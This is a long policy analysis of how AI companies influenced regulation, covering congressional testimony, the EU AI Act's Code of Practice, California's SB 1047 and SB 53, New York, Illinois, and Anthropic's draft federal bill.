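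Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for treating public comments alone as a means of information capture. But their method doesn't fully test Wagner's argument, because Wagner worries about sheer volume, and they adjusted for the length of each comment and left out attachments. A long comment full of unsourced technical claims would take a lot of work to check, but it would look harmless in their data. A company that reports its own unpublished tests may also have nothing to cite, so the low number of citations could reflect private knowledge as easily as a lack of knowledge.

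The researchers couldn't tell whether the comments affected any rules, partly because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. They cite mixed evidence from other fields. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments to reject them, which helps them defend a rule in court.

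### Who testifies to Congress

Committee hearings are easier to study than private meetings because Congress keeps lists of witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Fewer than one in ten of the witnesses came from companies.

| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
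| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Companies | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Labor unions | 2.3% |

The committee chair makes the final decision on most witness invitations, although the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Company executives therefore usually testify because a politician wants the public to hear them. Chairs sometimes want to learn from witnesses, but they may also want support for a position they already hold.

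Ban and colleagues compared witnesses by searching House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for words that suggest analysis rather than anecdote. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. A word count can't show whether an analysis is correct or complete, so a witness who described only the 18 reassuring tests could score very well.

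Companies, researchers and federal officials each made up a larger share of witnesses when a House committee was exploring an issue than when it was considering a specific bill. Trade associations, unions and membership groups had a larger share once there was a bill. Ban and colleagues think committees first want to learn about a subject and later want to know who will support or oppose the legislation.

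Testifying at early hearings could help companies, because an executive can influence what lawmakers think the problem is before anyone has written a definition for opponents to criticize. Researchers and officials can do the same, so companies gain an advantage only if the committee calls too few of them.

When the president's party did not control the House, committees heard less from the federal officials who would have to carry out the law. Those officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and committees called more researchers and more people from within Congress instead.

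Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues also compared the two House committees that had relied most on the office with the other committees. They estimate that the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at those two committees fell by at least 24 per cent.

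The office's staff had also helped these committees find experts and judge competing claims, and committees lost many of their own staff in the same year. This may explain why they did not call more outside experts to replace the lost advice. Two committees are a small sample, and other changes may have affected them, but the result suggests that a legislature needs some expertise of its own to make good use of outside experts.

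### The Senate's AI hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Eight of the 17 witnesses in the first five hearings came from technology companies, a more even split than Leach suggests in saying that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Leach counts two more witnesses, the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly from the industry. Company witnesses were a majority, five of nine, in the first three hearings, which covered general rules for AI.

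Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. Senators repeated some claims without the witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal included "curing cancer" in a list of AI's productive uses.

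The transcripts don't show that senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Leach quotes an executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA saying at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. The highest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call to pause training of the most powerful models.

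Altman's testimony on 16 May 2023 is the best-known case of an AI company asking for regulation. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the license if a developer broke safety standards. He also supported independent audits. He said a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects, which let anyone download and modify a model. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed at the same hearing and called for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself.

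An agency could withdraw the license Altman proposed, which would limit a company's power, so Leach overstates the case in writing that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Other critics worried that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors, as Stigler's theory would predict. Altman's exemption for smaller developers only partly addresses this concern, since a start-up would need a license as soon as it tried to build a model as capable as OpenAI's.

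OpenAI later moved away from the idea. In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, it called for a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, combined with relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous.

The change makes it less likely that OpenAI had a lasting plan to use licensing against its rivals. The company may have changed its mind as competition with China became a larger concern in Washington, or the 2023 offer may have carried little risk because Congress seemed unlikely to accept it. Congress never passed a licensing law, so OpenAI can't have captured one through its testimony. But a senator who relied on OpenAI's support for a licensing bill in 2023 would have lost that support within two years, much as Bauer-Kahan lost Workday's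 in California.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe before Altman's testimony. In 2022 it lobbied the European Union against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the planned AI Act, Time magazine reported in June 2023. The Act, which regulates many uses of AI, became law in 2024. Lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the process, which left those provisions relatively vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

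European experts told Wei and colleagues about other attempts to weaken the Act. Companies wanted a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for the most advanced models. One expert also mentioned efforts to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them.

Legal duties can depend on a technical number, such as the Act's computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. If the threshold were 10^26, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations could escape those duties, though the model would be just as capable. Few legislators could judge which threshold is better without asking someone who trains models.

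Companies also gained access to policymakers through personal connections. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the underlying models. The final Act kept binding duties for developers, so the three governments did not get all they wanted.

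Because the Act was vague, much of the detail went into a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply. The European Commission says that 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

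The early drafts would have required developers to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that they could consider, and this change became a focus of criticism. The final code lists four risks that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk category must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

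Critics blamed companies for weakening the EU's AI Code of Practice. Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, say that the code became weaker at every stage until its human rights protections were optional. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made a similar complaint in "How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice", an article that appeared shortly before the code's publication. *Regulating AI Agents* describes industry's influence on the code as significant and says the code leaves developers considerable discretion over how to comply.

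The Commission presents the code as a practical aid that gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The shorter list of risks may also have a legal justification, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can discriminate against people.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests that the code still went further than at least one large developer would accept. The critics have shown that protections weakened while companies were pressing for weaker rules, which is reason for suspicion. But the process had more than 1,000 participants, so the critics would need to link particular requests to particular edits to show that the companies caused the change.

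### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people close to the policy process, asking how companies influence it. Thirteen were with American experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other organizations, and the rest were with experts in the EU and Britain. The experts most often named these channels.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
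|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and take part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who inform policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for them | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

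Interviews are a good way to learn about informal influence, which leaves few public records, and these experts could speak anonymously. Their answers suggest that information overload, the kind of capture Wagner describes, was not the main concern. It was one of the channels in the researchers' framework but isn't among the six that experts named most.

Experts in 15 interviews thought companies engaged in agenda-setting, but that count doesn't measure how often it worked or whether it mattered more than advocacy. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, which would have made those channels easier to name. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. That avoided self-serving answers but left out the people who knew what the companies had asked for.

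Birhane and colleagues developed a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as private meetings and political contributions, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built from their own reading.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the stories from their own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Eleven Reuters stories contained no mechanism. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

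Many of the 249 instances wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The list includes "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks copyright law may do real harm, but it hasn't changed the law. In a summary of their work, Birhane and colleagues describe the instances more cautiously as cases "fitting capture patterns".

The study is more useful as a catalog of tactics and arguments than as evidence of their effect. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. A legislator who hears either argument from a witness can ask which rule would stop which product, and at what cost. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't show whether any of the mechanisms affected regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. A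 count of news stories can't justify that.

Neither team measured changes in law, because neither followed a provision from a company's request to the final text. To do that, a researcher would need the wording before the company gave its advice, a record of what the company asked for, and the wording afterwards. Europe's Code of Practice comes closest to making this possible because its drafts are public, but it is harder to find out what the companies said in their workshops and private meetings.

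## How did AI developers change the first state laws on catastrophic risk?

AI developers helped turn the first state laws on catastrophic risk into laws about disclosure. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report what goes wrong. The companies' influence is easiest to judge for SB 1047, because Anthropic's requests are public and anyone can compare them with the text the legislature passed.

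### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and control them.

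Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep enough detail about its tests for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and from 2026 it would have needed an outside audit every year.

The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

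The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have paid $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for the next. But the state could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Earlier versions of the bill had no such limit, and Anthropic had pressed for a similar limit.

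### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sets standards for a protocol and can sue a company that falls short even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough about best practice to prescribe it. The company had spent months on its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

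It proposed that developers write whatever protocol they thought best. The state would check that they published it, carried it out and told the truth about it. If a catastrophe followed and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability.

Wiener amended the bill in August. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all that the company proposed. Calvin summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

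| Anthropic's request | What the legislature passed |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm to dishonesty, a missing or ignored protocol, or an imminent catastrophe | Largely adopted for penalties, but the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation |
| Count the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over its main powers and could write binding rules for auditors |
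| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Rejected, though contractors' duties became lighter |
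| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Rejected, leaving the limit at 72 hours |

Other people wanted some of the same changes. Calvin credits academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and says start-ups had complained about the pricing rule. Even so, the evidence of influence is much better than for Workday's hiring bill, because it includes a dated letter, a statement from the sponsor and the final text.

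Some of the changes improved the bill. The earlier text required developers to describe specific tests before training began, but a training run can last for months and reveal abilities that nobody planned to test. The final version instead required developers to record the tests before release.

The change to penalties is harder to defend. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, and nothing bad happens for a year. Under the final text, the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but could have fined the company only by showing an imminent threat. Liability after a disaster is a weak substitute because a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage. The final bill was even softer than Anthropic's proposal on one point. The proposal would have let the state act against a company for failing to publish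 a protocol, but under the bill's wording that failure alone carried no civil penalty.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Wiener had made substantial concessions and received a cautious letter in return. This was roughly what Anthropic had promised in July, when it said it might or might not support a bill with only some of its changes.

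### The opponents and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued mainly that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security and a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies down. It said little about the bill's individual duties. Accepting every edit Anthropic wanted would not have met OpenAI's objection to state regulation. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

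Meta said the bill required developers to meet "standards that don't exist" and made unrealistic demands of those who publish open-source models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A developer can't control what other people do with such a model once they have downloaded it. The final text partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and counting a harm only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it.

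Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener disputed. The warning was based on a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's tests. The August amendments removed that clause.

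Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not accept OpenAI's view that regulation should be left to the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

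These reasons do not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later to the day, since it also singles out the largest models and uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as the vetoed bill. SB 53 dropped the provisions that restricted developers most, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown duty and the annual audit. These changes fit the suspicion that industry opposition mattered more than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message, but they don't prove it, because he had also asked for firmer evidence and had since received it.

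### How voluntary policies became law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law, so the companies were not the bill's only source. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety law. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

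According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, the security of its models and its internal governance. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

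The largest companies already had safety policies of the kind SB 53 requires. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and noted that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. SB 53 made publication a legal duty, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

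The law makes a company's safety promises enforceable, which is a real gain. If a company's framework says it will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it now breaks the law. Before 2026, it would only have broken a voluntary promise. The law also covers large developers that never made the promise or want to abandon it.

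But the company decides what the framework promises. If a test is burdensome, the developer can publish a new framework that requires less and comply with that instead. The $1 million fine is also small for the developers with the heaviest duties. They have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's sales.

Anthropic had itself described this weakness in its letter to Newsom, warning that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little worse than public disapproval. It recommended adding stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 adopted the transparency requirements but not the added liability. The law sets a workable minimum standard for honesty but almost none for what a safety policy must contain.

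An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of the bill that would have required outside audits from 2030, to give enough auditors time to set up in business, but the final law doesn't require them. A later analysis by the same committee records that TechNet, a technology trade group, and other industry associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though it adds that some of the groups might not have caught up with recent changes. The timing suggests that legislators dropped the audits as a concession to industry, but without the groups' letters, nobody can tell whether they asked for the audit requirement to be removed.

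The deadline for reporting incidents also changed. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in 2024, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, but the legislature turned it down. The 24-hour exception addresses the most obvious objection to a longer limit, so this may be a case where a company's operating experience led to a sensible rule. New York and Illinois nevertheless chose 72 hours.

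### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Like SB 1047, it barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It was narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

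Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that the legislature later amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that the agreed amendment would make the act nearly identical to California's law. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline, gave officials rulemaking authority, and required large developers to keep the state informed about who owned them.

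As in California, the governor therefore had the most influence on the outcome, after the legislature had voted. Bargaining at that stage is hard for outsiders to follow because there are no hearings and no committee analysis of each draft.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits.

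OpenAI had reportedly also backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it published its safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. In 2024, Anthropic had proposed letting courts use a developer's published documents against it if it was careless, whereas under SB 3444 publication would have helped protect a careless developer. An injured person would have had to prove at least recklessness, even if the developer had plainly been negligent.

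| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state could sue for damages | Fines for breaking the law's own duties | As in California | As in California |
| Before release | Test, add safeguards, and do not release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California | Much as in California |
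| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for later violations |
| Companies' positions | Anthropic cautiously favorable; OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed | Anthropic in favor; trade groups opposed unless amended | A committee with AI industry money campaigned against its sponsor | Anthropic and OpenAI in favor |

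The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois has no system for licensing or overseeing the auditors, and the developer hires them. This weakens the audit, because an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set binding rules for auditors, a power that worried Anthropic at the time.

### Where the harm threshold came from

All three laws depend on a definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold determines which dangers a developer must assess and plan for, and these duties apply before any such harm occurs.

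The harm must also come from a single incident. If 30 people die in an attack and 25 are badly hurt, the total of 55 meets the threshold. But suppose criminals use a model to steal $5,000 from each of 400,000 people. The losses come to $2 billion, yet a developer could argue that these are 400,000 small incidents and that its framework doesn't have to cover them.

The thresholds for catastrophic harm changed several times. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" and $500 million in damage. The early version of SB 53 described in the Assembly committee's analysis used more than 100 casualties and $1 billion, which made the financial threshold harder to reach. By the later analysis, the casualty figure had fallen to 50, which made that threshold easier to reach.

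No public document shows who proposed raising the sum above $500 million or cutting the number of people from 100 to 50. Anthropic used the final figures again in its federal draft, but the letters don't support crediting a company with them. In 2024 Anthropic accepted "mass casualties" and $500 million without asking for a higher sum, and the cut to 50 people came while trade groups still opposed the bill.

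Once California had adopted the definition, other lawmakers copied it. New York had passed a bill with a threshold of 100 people, but switched to California's wording at signing. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that Massachusetts bill S. 2630 reproduced the adopted text, while bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah built on the California approach and added other duties. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan has largely the same definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft omits the single-incident requirement, so it might cover the 400,000 thefts.

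A legislator who copies the clause gets a definition that developers already know how to apply. But no state seems to have published an analysis of why the threshold should be 50 people or why the harm must happen all at once. As more states adopt the definition, people become less likely to question either choice.

### Amodei's account

In a long post in December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics who said the company had supported weak laws. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a full Chinese translation in its report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

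Amodei writes that he spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047. He drafted alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the letter asking for amendments. He believed that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive, and he did not consider Anthropic, which then had about 500 people, large. He says he tried to soften the other companies' opposition and nearly succeeded. He also says that one investor made mafia-style threats against Anthropic to get it to oppose the bill outright.

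The letters support the outline of this story, and the veto shows he was right to worry about the governor. His theory about neutrality is harder to test because OpenAI, Google and Meta never changed their positions. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, endorsed the bill in August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed it.

Amodei also says he read public-choice economics, the field that includes Stigler's theory, to see whether the charge of regulatory capture was fair. He concluded that capture happens in some industries but that it makes almost no sense to apply the idea to AI regulation as critics do. He is not a neutral judge, and some of Anthropic's requests reduced what the state could do to the company, whatever his motives were.

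Amodei says that Anthropic wrote a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's authors then compromised so that at least one other large developer would not oppose it. If so, a company's text was stricter than the law that passed, and pressure from its competitors weakened the bill. That would be an important counterexample to the usual account of industry drafting. But the post does not include the draft or identify the other company or the clauses that the legislators gave up.

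He also says that SB 53 opened the way for Anthropic to promote stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in Illinois, but the evidence is uneven.

| State | What other sources show |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which became law with an audit duty that California and New York lack. OpenAI endorsed it too |
| Massachusetts | Anthropic split from other large companies over a Senate proposal for independent evaluations |
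| Tennessee, Utah | Legislators introduced bills that went beyond California's, including plans to protect children. Their existence does not show what Anthropic did |
| Florida, Louisiana | Neither is among the states that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named as having such bills early in 2026, and Amodei does not say which bills he means |

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted more than the lightest workable rules comes from Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic would have had little reason to break with its rivals over this if it wanted only light rules, because the duty would fall on it too.

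### Money in elections

Developers and their investors have also tried to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

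On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In his post, Amodei presents this kind of spending as a defense against Leading the Future, which started with about five times as much money.

Spending of this kind could affect a law even if nobody proposes edits to it. A legislator who has watched a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign may drop an audit clause before introducing a bill, and comparing drafts would not reveal the omission. Anthropic's donation raises a similar problem because a legislator who expects the company's help at the next election has a reason to accept its amendments, whether they are good or bad.

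## What did Anthropic's draft federal bill say, and why did safety advocates object?

Anthropic's draft would have made frontier developers hire outside evaluators and let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model. Safety advocates objected that the court process was too hard to use, and that the draft would override existing state laws without letting a federal agency strengthen the rules later. On most of these points, the draft was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and on some it was weaker than Anthropic's own recommendations from four months earlier.

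### From framework to bill text

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the risks of AI were now "clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency laws to binding regulation. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them poorly.

The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

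The framework was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and gave legislators several options. An agency might act when a developer skipped a required report, chose an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access, or when a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency might impose fines, forbid further releases or restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to sue instead of acting alone. Even then, the agency could be allowed to issue a temporary order in an emergency, but the order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

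Anthropic argued that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. President Trump was already urging Congress to supersede state rules, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), so the company was placing a condition on something the White House wanted.

Politico published the resulting draft bill on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his reply. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework "could look like in bill form" and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Press reports had said the company was pitching the bill. Both accounts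 could be true, since a lobbyist may promote an idea for months before an office asks to see it written as a bill.

### The bills already in Congress

Two House members had published their own text months earlier. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her.

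On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them twice a year. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws on AI model development. The publication and audit duties would also expire after three years, so Congress would have to return to the subject.

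Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. The sponsors had released the draft to collect such objections before they introduced a bill.

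They introduced a narrower one, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Also publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor to check compliance with it |
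| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough |

The top tier addresses the main flaw in California's SB 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework. A licensed evaluator would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. A developer that broke the transparency rules, for example by publishing its framework late, could be fined $1 million for each day of the violation.

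The act also gives a Commerce official rulemaking authority. The official must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year after that. The official may also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. If a company found a way to train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 calculations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

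The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) summarizes its view of the bill in the title *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a separate bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that people following the talks considered it the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on its text, which the senators had not released. Anthropic's draft may therefore be unusual mainly because someone leaked it. Other companies may have asked for weaker or stronger clauses in comments that no outsider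 has seen.

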